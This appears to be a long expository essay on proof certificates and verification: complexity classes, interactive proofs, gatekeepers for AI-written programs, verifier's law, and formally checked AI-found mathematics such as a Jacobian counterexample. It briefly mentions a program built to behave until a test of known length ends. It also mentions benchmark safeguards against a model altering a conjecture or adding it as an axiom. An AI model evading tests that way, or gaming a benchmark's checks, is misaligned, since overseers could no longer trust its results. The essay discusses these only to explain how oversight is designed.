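A salesman wants to visit every city on a list once and return home. The certificate for the claim "there is a route of length at most L" is the route itself. The checker confirms that each city appears once and adds up the distances. The claim "no shorter route exists" concerns all the other routes, and 20 cities have about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them.

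Sometimes a short argument rules out every shorter route. Suppose six cities form two clusters of three, with 1 km between cities in the same cluster and 10 km between cities in different clusters. A round trip that visits all of one cluster and then all of the other is 24 km long. Any round trip has six legs and must cross between the clusters at least twice, so its length is at least 2 · 10 + 4 · 1 = 24 km. This proves that 24 km is optimal without listing the 60 possible routes.

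That argument depends on the clusters. On other maps it gives only a weak lower bound, and no known kind of argument is short for every map.

There is good reason to doubt that one exists. The travelling-salesman problem is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and that a program can quickly translate any question from any family in NP into a question about routes with the same answer. Suppose every true claim that no shorter route exists had a short certificate. Then anyone could certify a "no" to any NP question by translating it into a question about routes and certifying the "no" there. Every family in NP would also be in co-NP, and the two classes would be equal.

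Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in the field, because if P equalled NP, co-NP would equal both.

Someone who claims to have the *shortest* route therefore claims both that a route of that length exists and that no route is shorter. The route itself certifies the first claim, but the second may have no short certificate. As with linear programs, a lower bound below the route's length still limits how much longer the route can be than the shortest one.

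### Answers that must survive every challenge

Many useful tasks require something that works in all cases, such as a repaired program that is correct on every input. Questions of this kind have the form "is there a proposal a such that, for every challenge u, the test V(x, a, u) succeeds?" The proposal alone is not a certificate, because the checker would still have to try every u, and inputs of 100 bits give 2¹⁰⁰ challenges.

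Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, states when a certificate can replace these challenges. There are three requirements:

- If the checker accepts, the proposal must survive every challenge.
- Every proposal that survives must have a certificate whose length stays within a fixed polynomial bound.
- A single checker must handle the whole family in polynomial time.

Circuits made only of XOR gates meet these requirements. Such a circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs, counting repeats, are 1. An input that appears twice cancels out, so x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₃ always equals x₂ ⊕ x₃. A checker can therefore compare two such circuits by cancelling repeats and seeing which inputs remain, without trying any values. For the hardest families of this form, however, Lu points out that a certificate system meeting all three requirements would put them in NP, which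 would imply NP = co-NP.

Trying a sample of challenges does not meet the requirements. In one of Lu's examples, a program must return an item from a three-item list, or a default value if the requested position is out of range. A faulty repair passes tests at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at position −1 it returns the third item instead of the default.

Lu's paper is one of three 2026 preprints that apply complexity or computability theory to AI, none of which has been tested much. Its result on certificates follows from standard definitions, and Lu claims no new separation between complexity classes. It is mainly useful as a checklist for anyone who proposes replacing open-ended criticism of an AI system's work with a certificate.

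### Chess on larger boards

In chess, White can force a win if White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on until checkmate. The natural certificate is a complete strategy. If Black has 30 legal replies at each turn, a strategy for mate in two must cover 30 replies. For mate in five it must cover 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences of replies, and for mate in ten about 2 × 10¹³.

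Ordinary chess has a fixed board size and finitely many positions, so theorists study how difficulty grows in a version on n × n boards, with more pieces as n increases. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win in this version is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of families of questions that a program can answer in exponential time. Generalised chess is in this class, and every other question in the class translates quickly into a chess position.

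If every winning position in generalised chess had a short certificate, every family in EXPTIME would be in NP. The two classes would then be equal, since a program can answer any NP question in exponential time by trying all the certificates. Researchers believe that NP ≠ EXPTIME, and therefore that some winning positions have no short certificate, but they have not proved it. They have proved that P ≠ EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve generalised chess.

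*NEXPTIME* is a still larger class, in which a "yes" has a certificate of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time. One example is whether a graph with 2ⁿ vertices can be coloured with three colours, given only a small circuit that computes which vertices share an edge. The natural certificate is a list of 2ⁿ colours. Theorists have proved that NP ≠ NEXPTIME, so the hardest families of questions in NEXPTIME, including this one, cannot have short certificates for every "yes".

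### Programs that may never stop

For some questions, certificates exist but there is no computable upper bound on their length. If a program eventually halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it halts. If an upper bound on this number could be computed from the program's length, anyone could run the program up to the bound and conclude that it would never halt if it was still running. That would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

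The same reasoning applies to written proofs. Some sound proof systems can prove every true statement of the form "this program halts". If a computable function bounded the length of the shortest proof in such a system, a program could decide whether any given program halts by searching all proofs up to that length.

No sound checker has a certificate for every true claim of the form "this program never halts", even if certificates can be of any length. If one did, a program could decide halting, which is impossible, by searching at the same time for a certificate that a given program halts and a certificate that it never does. Any fixed proof system that proves no false claims of this kind therefore leaves some true ones unproved.

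Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program written by an AI assistant may run, based on the program's code. Suppose the program must never perform a certain operation. If it does perform it, the number of steps it takes to get there is a finite certificate of the violation. But no sound checker can have a certificate for every safe program.

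One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. He ran it on every even number up to 2,000,004 without a violation, but a run of any length leaves larger numbers unchecked.

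He also shows how to build a safe program that a given sound checker cannot certify. The program, which is only slightly longer than the checker, searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that the checker accepts. No such certificate can exist, because the program would then be unsafe and the sound checker would have accepted a false claim. The program therefore searches forever and never performs the forbidden operation.

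Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can use this argument to conclude that the program is safe. The program therefore lacks a certificate only for that checker. A stronger checker could accept the argument as a proof, but some other safe program would have no certificate that the stronger checker accepts.

A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the limit on some programs. He adds that short certificates for both safe and unsafe programs under a time limit would put EXPTIME in NP, as short certificates for generalised chess would.

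The ingredients of these proofs are classical, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges, so the basic impossibility is not in doubt. Its practical importance is less clear, because the theorem concerns a gatekeeper who must approve every safe program, while a real gatekeeper can refuse any program submitted without a certificate.

### Asking the prover questions

So far, the prover has written one message and the checker has made no random choices. If the checker can ask unpredictable questions, it can verify claims for which nobody knows a short certificate.

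Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the vertices of one produces the other. The relabelling certifies that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. A prover can still convince a checker that two graphs are not isomorphic by answering questions. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result, and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover is right only half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of answering 20 such questions correctly.

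Interactive proofs need randomness to extend beyond NP. If the checker made no random choices, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary certificate.

A similar method can prove how many assignments of values make a logical formula true. Suppose the prover claims that three of the four ways to set x and y to 0 or 1 make "x or y" true. The checker rewrites the formula as p(x, y) = x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by the prime 101.

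1. The prover sends f(x) = x + 1 and claims that it equals p(x, 0) + p(x, 1). The checker confirms that f(0) + f(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 37, for x. Since f(37) = 38, the prover must now show that p(37, 0) + p(37, 1) = 38. It sends g(y) = 37 − 36y and claims that this equals p(37, y). The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 37 + 1 = 38.
3. The checker picks another random number, say 5, for y and works out p(37, 5) itself. Both p(37, 5) and g(5) are −143, which is 59 modulo 101, so it accepts.

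A prover who falsely claimed that all four settings work would have to send a different line with f(0) + f(1) = 4, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines agree for at most one value of x, in this case 0. If the checker picks 37, the prover must defend the false value 75 instead of the correct 38, and it needs a lucky pick in the next step to succeed. Its total chance of success is at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime lowers it.

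A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, but the conversation has only 100 rounds of this kind. The polynomials can have higher degrees, and the prime must exceed 2¹⁰⁰ so that different counts leave different remainders.

The method can also show that a formula is never true, by proving that the count is zero. The claim that no shorter route exists translates into such a claim, so it has an interactive proof even though nobody knows a short certificate for it in general.

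Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this technique around 1990. Adi Shamir soon extended it to all of *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs with a single prover cannot settle questions outside PSPACE, so the result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. PSPACE includes generalised chess if a rule ends every game after a number of moves that is polynomial in n. Debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems, draws on the same theory.

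Without such a rule, generalised chess is not known to be in PSPACE, but two provers are enough for a checker to verify answers about it. The checker questions them separately about overlapping parts of one enormous certificate and compares their answers. Neither prover knows what the other is asked, so they cannot reliably agree unless both answer from the same fixed text. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that this method can verify exactly the problems in NEXPTIME, which contains EXPTIME. Because NP ≠ NEXPTIME, some of these problems provably have no short certificates.

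Randomness can also reduce how much of a certificate the checker reads. Spot checks work badly on ordinary proofs, because a checker that reads three random lines of a 1,000-line proof misses a single wrong line 997 times in 1,000. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover writes the certificate in a longer form, designed so that any text offered in support of a false claim fails a substantial share of the possible spot checks. Every NP claim has a proof of this kind, and the checker needs to read only a fixed number of its symbols, however long the proof is. Repeating the check reduces the chance of error.

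| Form of proof | Claims it covers | Conditions on the prover | Conditions on the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written certificate | NP | None | Makes no random choices |
| Conversation with one prover | PSPACE | Cannot predict the random choices | Asks a polynomial number of questions |
| Conversation with two provers | NEXPTIME | Can plan together but cannot communicate during questioning | Questions each prover separately |
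| Spot-checked proof | NP | Fixes the whole text before the spot checks | Reads a fixed number of symbols |

In every row, the checker works in polynomial time and follows its procedure, while the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. Assuming unlimited power is cautious for soundness, because a checker that can withstand an unlimited prover can also withstand a real one. But completeness guarantees only that an unlimited prover can demonstrate the truth, and a real one may be unable to. In the counting example, an honest prover sends polynomials that are sums over all the remaining settings, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute them in general for large formulas.

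### Existence, cost and precision

An experiment by Lu separates whether an acceptable answer exists from how much work it takes to find one. A search program had to repair small logical programs by choosing the right combination of gates, and a checker compared each attempt with the required behaviour on every input. In the largest setting, 2,187 repair tasks had a solution. Trying candidates in a fixed order took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. A second method, which used the checker's counterexamples to discard candidates that were bound to fail, took about 10. Both methods solved every task, so the second reduced the number of calls without changing which tasks had a solution. The experiment involved no neural network, and the count leaves out the work of discarding candidates.

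Membership in a complexity class is also a poor guide to any single question. Given the results about travelling salesmen and generalised chess, no system of short certificates is likely to cover every case, but many individual cases have short proofs, as the six cities do. The classes do not apply to one fixed question, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, and both are fast. This is why Lu requires one checker for the whole family of questions.

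The hard cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 30.2% did nothing forbidden in their first 8 steps, so a test of that length missed them. A test of 128 steps caught all the programs he classified as unsafe. But programs written by an AI system are not random, and a program designed to defeat a test of known length could do nothing forbidden until the test ended.

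A family in NP can also have certificates too long to use in practice. A certificate whose length grows as n¹⁰ counts as short in the theory, but for n = 1,000 it could have 10³⁰ symbols.

All of this assumes a question with a definite specification. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, considers what happens without one. He measures how much of the uncertainty about the desired output remains once the question is known, and divides the remainder into a part that more information could remove and a part that is subjective. This gives three kinds of task:

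- In a *fully verifiable* task, such as arithmetic, the question determines the answer.
- In an *ideally verifiable* task, such as a medical diagnosis, the answer would be determined if the model had all the relevant information.
- In an *unverifiable* task, such as creative writing, what counts as correct depends on the reader even when all the available information is known.

Majumdar proves that no deterministic checker that sees only the question and the answer can be perfectly accurate on an unverifiable task. If the task is "write a moving poem", this is because two readers can disagree about the same poem, but the checker must give it one verdict. A specification can allow for many good answers, so having many of them does not by itself make a task unverifiable. A program can check the task "write a poem that follows this rhyme scheme", but that is a different task from writing a moving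 poem.

The names of the other two categories are stronger than their definitions. A question is "fully verifiable" if it determines its answer, even if nobody can check that answer. For example, the length of the shortest route through a set of cities is fully verifiable, although nobody knows a short certificate for it in general. Majumdar links his three categories to P, NP and problems without efficient checkers, but warns that this is not a formal equivalence and that a fully verifiable task may be intractable.

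His comparison of missing information to an NP certificate is especially loose. An NP certificate adds no new facts, because a solver with enough time could work it out from the question alone. A patient's blood test result does add a fact, and no calculation from the question can confirm that it is genuine. One division can show that a factor of 8,633 invented by a model is wrong, but an invented test result may look just like a real one.

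## Which tasks beyond human ability have certificates in practice?

An overseer judging a particular answer needs to know whether anyone has designed a certificate for that kind of task. The first four tasks in this table have certificates that can settle a precisely stated question. Chess has such certificates for some positions, and the last three tasks have none for the answer itself.

| Task | Answer | Available certificate | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
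|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a conjecture | "True" or "false" | A formal proof of the conjecture or its negation | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant, and whether it matters |
| Construct a mathematical object | For example, a graph or a set of polynomials | The object, with any data needed to check it | An object with these properties exists | Whether other cases have such an object |
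| Optimise | A route, schedule or packing | The proposal and a bound that equals its value | No better proposal exists | Whether the stated goal is the right one |
| Write a program | Code | A proof that the code meets its specification | The code is correct on every input | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Evaluate a chess position | "White wins", or a score such as +0.7 | A complete strategy for a forced win, but nothing for a score | White wins against every defence | The true result of most positions |
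| Forecast an event | A probability, such as 70% | None | – | Whether 70% was the right figure, even after the event |
| Judge a legal case | A ruling with reasons | None for the ruling, only for details such as quotations | The quoted law exists | Whether the ruling applies the law properly |
| Choose a research strategy | A plan | None | – | Whether another plan would have done better |

### A counterexample anyone can check

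The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n numbers into n others. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map is computed from its partial derivatives at a point. If it is not zero, the map is reversible near that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. This is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial with a constant derivative a has the form ax + b. For more variables, the question had been open since 1939, as Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*.

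On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map, which sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
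- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The certificate is this map together with the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). A checker first confirms that all three points have the same image. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. This gives

- f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
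- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The other two points also go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse of any kind, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

The checker must also confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The determinant is a polynomial, so a computer algebra program can multiply it out and confirm that every term except the constant −2 cancels. Evaluating it at many points would test only a necessary condition.

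A person can do the same calculation with a change of variables adapted from the mathematician Terence Tao, who explains the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For x ≠ 0, let b = 1 + xy and c = 1 − 3xy/2 − x²z/2. The map becomes

- f₁ = b(1 + b − 2b²c)/x²
- f₂ = 2(1 + 2b − 3b²c)/x
- f₃ = 2xc

The step from (x, y, z) to (x, b, c) has determinant −x³/2, and the step from (x, b, c) to the three outputs has determinant 4/x³. The determinant of the full map is their product, which is −2 whenever x ≠ 0. Because this determinant is a polynomial, it also equals −2 at x = 0.

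Tao gives a rough count to show that brute force was unlikely to find this map. For three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, the determinant can have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients would have to vanish. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post prints 1,299, but the formula beside it gives 1,329.)

Tao also explains that the map works because it amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different linear factors splits into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, so three inputs give the same product. Near any one of these inputs, however, it is clear which root belongs to the linear factor, so the product determines both factors.

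*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the example with Isabelle/HOL, the proof-checking program that Mehlhorn and others used for their checkers. It also proves that extending the example to more variables, while leaving the extra ones unchanged, gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. This does not settle the two-variable case, which *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) still listed as open in November.

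Only a false conjecture can have a counterexample. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true in three dimensions, the certificate would have had to be a general proof, because no single map could have established it.

### Benchmarks that ask for an object

Two collections of unsolved problems test AI systems on tasks whose answers a program can check. HorizonMath has 101 problems, which ask for exact formulas, better solutions to optimisation problems, or objects that nobody has constructed. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, has 50, each with a verifier program written by the mathematician who proposed it. *OEIS OPEN* (2026), by Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, makes four criticisms of this format.

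His main objection is that the format excludes most research mathematics, because the vast majority of open problems require proving a general statement, not finding an object. He gives no count, but a later release of AI-written mathematics offers some support. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that counterexamples settled only 78 (21%) of the 372 problems that an OpenAI model was claimed to have solved or partly solved in October 2026. The sample includes only claimed successes, so the share among all open problems could be quite different.

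He also objects that passing the check may be evidence rather than proof. HorizonMath accepts an exact formula if it matches a known numerical value to many digits, which is necessary for the formula to be correct but not sufficient. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to more than 25 digits but is not a whole number. HorizonMath describes accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

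The third criticism is that the checking programs, which people write separately for each problem or type of problem, can be inadequate. HorizonMath needs a language model to reject answers that copy the numerical value into the formula. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection because their verifiers did not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

Finally, the check is one-sided. If the required object does not exist, no answer can pass, and a solver gets no credit for proving this. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason.

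The first and last criticisms concern which problems the format can cover, and do not weaken a certificate that someone has found. For the Jacobian counterexample, the check is a proof. The second and third criticisms are more serious for an overseer because they mean an accepted answer can be wrong.

### OEIS Open

Adamczewski instead requires a *formal proof*, written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. He uses Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

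A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases in a few lines that a checker can verify. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even because the numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, and their sum is 2(m + n). The checker confirms this identity once, for all integers m and n.

OEIS Open, which Epoch AI released in August 2026, consists of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) prepared them for *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Starting with 2,649 open conjectures, they had Google's model Gemini choose 500 that seemed interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based agent translated these into Lean. The researchers dropped eight for technical reasons.

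The model must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so the task can be solved even if the conjecture is false, though a few conjectures could in principle be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Each model works in an environment with a standard set of tools, including a Lean installation and mathematical software, until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit. Only the text of its proof leaves this environment. A second environment compiles the proof, and a third checks it against a clean copy of the conjecture, so a model gains nothing by altering the conjecture or adding it as an axiom.

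Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%, with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. A second checking program lowered that total to 144. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, the more elaborate system that Tsoukalas and colleagues built, had resolved 44, or 9%, at a similar cost per solution, though with an older model.

On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a spending limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol 43% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29%. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent that could delegate work made a difference. A tenfold increase in spending raised the share resolved by roughly ten percentage points, and this gain showed no clear limit.

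One of the conjectures is that the remainders of 1², 2², …, n² on division by n add up to at most (n² − 1)/2, rounded down. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the bound is 12. Checking more values of n could refute the conjecture but not prove it. A model proved it for every n, at a cost of $86.

In another example, the counterexample itself contains a general claim. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that only 1, 4 and 6 have exactly one representation as π(k(k + 1)) + π(m(m + 1)/2), where k and m are positive whole numbers and π(N) is the number of primes up to N. A model refuted this with the number 51,156, whose only representation is 58 + 51,098, from k = 16 and m = 1,119. These values of k and m prove only that a representation exists, so the formal proof also includes a computation that rules out every other pair.

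The conjectures were open, but they may not have been beyond human ability. Adamczewski thinks most had received little attention. Sun alone proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links. Adamczewski also used the existing Lean translations without changing them, and some may differ in meaning from the original conjectures. The results show that models can settle open questions and prove their answers, but not how well they would do on questions that many experts have tried and failed to settle.

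### Checked and unchecked AI-written mathematics

Since then, AI companies have claimed solutions to far more famous problems, some with certificates and some without. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for each result. In its next large release, on 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that "many" of these proofs have been formalized and promises more.

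Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for about 156 of the 372 results (42%). Only human readers could check the rest. Leech and colleagues added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The unformalized results need expert readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had described the correctness of such research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

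Unchecked results can also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper in the release on whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either. By contrast, the release's best-known result in number theory, which restricts where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, has a Lean proof whose statement is only nine lines long.

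On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the committee deciding what to do with the proof wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim. The same article describes an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, whose Lean proof differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. The researcher who found the mismatch says the Lean proof probably solves the problem. It does not, however, certify the paper's argument.

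Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November, had a certificate but no conventional paper. The 1859 hypothesis states where the zeros of the zeta function lie and has consequences for how the primes are distributed. He found the proof with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he said a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

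Computers checked it within about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on the Lean community blog. They had confirmed four things:

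- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had examined it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two comparison programs.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several independent ones.

Human checking can be much slower. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it when Understanding AI published *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* on 24 November.

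Whether a mathematical result has a certificate therefore depends less on the kind of problem than on whether someone has formalized the proof. The formalization can come long after the discovery. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and Anthropic reports that Claude recently produced the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to the report.

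### Optimisation and software

Some travelling-salesman problems far larger than the six-city example also have certificates. In 2006 William Cook and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points in a problem from computer-chip production and proved that it was the shortest. Their method splits the possible routes into groups and uses linear programs to show that no group contains a shorter route. If a solver runs out of time before dealing with every group, it can still report the best lower bound it has proved.

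For software, the certificate is a proof that the code meets its specification on every input. Euclid's algorithm can be written as a loop that replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder of a divided by b, until the second number is 0. The proof relies on a *loop invariant*, a statement that remains true throughout the run. Here the statement is that the current pair has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair. A checker confirms four points:

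- The statement is true at the start, when the current pair is the original pair.
- One pass through the loop keeps it true, because any number that divides a and b also divides r, and any number that divides b and r also divides a.
- When the second number reaches 0, the first is the greatest common divisor.
- The second number gets smaller on each pass, so the loop must end.

These four points cover every pair of positive whole numbers, whereas a test covers only one pair. A loop invariant is also a condition that every correct run satisfies, but here it is part of a certificate because the checker proves it for all runs and derives the program's correctness from it.

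Programmers have written much longer proofs of this kind for CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and for seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts could state precisely what each program should do. Most software has no complete specification, and a requirement such as "the website is pleasant to use" would be hard to turn into one.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei connects easy checking with progress in AI. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* he proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

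- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalable to verify*: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei argues that trial-and-error training works best when a system can make many attempts and learn a lot from each. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. However, people can write answer keys only for questions that a human can answer.

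Factoring large numbers is a hard case for the law. One multiplication checks a proposed pair of factors, so the task meets the first four conditions, yet nobody has published a practical way to factor the 617-digit numbers that protect much internet traffic. It fails the fifth condition, continuous reward, because a number close to a factor is no better than any other wrong answer. Wei says that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems can replace a continuous reward, but the average gives no signal if every attempt fails. The law also applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve" and doesn't specify when they will be solved, so no current failure can refute it.

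Checking the Riemann proof took much longer than a few seconds, so that task fails Wei's second condition, but a model still helped to solve it. A system can apply skills learned on easily checked problems to ones that are slower to check. Wei's conditions therefore describe good training tasks better than they predict which tasks AI can do.

He also uses "verify" to mean more than checking a certificate. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, which he says meets all five conditions. A program can check a packing and rank it against others, which is enough for training. But proving that no smaller hexagon would work requires a matching lower bound, which a valid packing does not provide. He also writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can notice a button that does nothing, but not a flaw that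 exposes users' passwords.

A good training signal can produce a superhuman system whose individual answers nobody can check, as happened in chess. The rules decide the result of every finished game, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in 2017. AlphaZero became stronger than any human, but its estimate that a particular position favoured White came with no certificate. Exhaustive tables give the exact result under perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but nobody knows that result for the starting position.

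Forecasting fails the second condition, unless the questions are about past events whose outcomes the model does not know. Even a known outcome is weak evidence about the quality of one forecast, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. If events happen 70% of the time, and we score forecasts by squared error, a forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 60% by an average of 0.01 per question. But the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.09 on a single question, so it takes more than 300 independent questions for the expected total lead to reach two standard deviations. We can therefore compare forecasters over many questions, but we can't certify a single forecast this way.

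Legal judgment often fails the first condition. A checker can confirm that a cited case exists, that a quotation is accurate and that a claim arrived before the deadline. But judges who agree about all the facts may still disagree about whether someone took "reasonable care". An appeal court can settle the dispute by its authority, but its ruling does not prove that the lower court was wrong.

Wei acknowledges that some proposals take far longer to verify than to make. He writes that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A trial can at least compare many people on the diet with many who are not. A research strategy is harder to test, because a laboratory that spends five years on one plan usually never learns what another plan would have achieved in that time.

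Individual results from a research programme can have certificates even though the choice of programme does not. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) makes the related point that a Lean proof helps to verify a result's logic, but not whether the result is new or the question is important. A planner who asks an AI system which problems to work on next has to judge the advice without such a proof.

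## What can still be wrong after a certificate is accepted or the tests pass?

A sound checker guarantees that an accepted answer meets the specification, but the specification may not be what the user wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes one line. The proof is valid, but the function is useless, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

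The certificate proves that R(x, y) holds, but the relation the user cares about exists only as an intention. No checker can prove that the two relations agree, because a formal proof would need a formal statement of both. Someone has to read the specification and judge whether it matches what the user meant.

### When the formal statement differs from the intended one

In formal mathematics this fault is known as *misformalization*. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in it, and the paper sorts such errors into three levels:

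- *Translation*: the written problem is clear and correct, but the Lean statement differs from it.
- *Underspecified*: the written problem leaves out details that its author expected readers to supply.
- *Source*: the written problem is not what its author intended.

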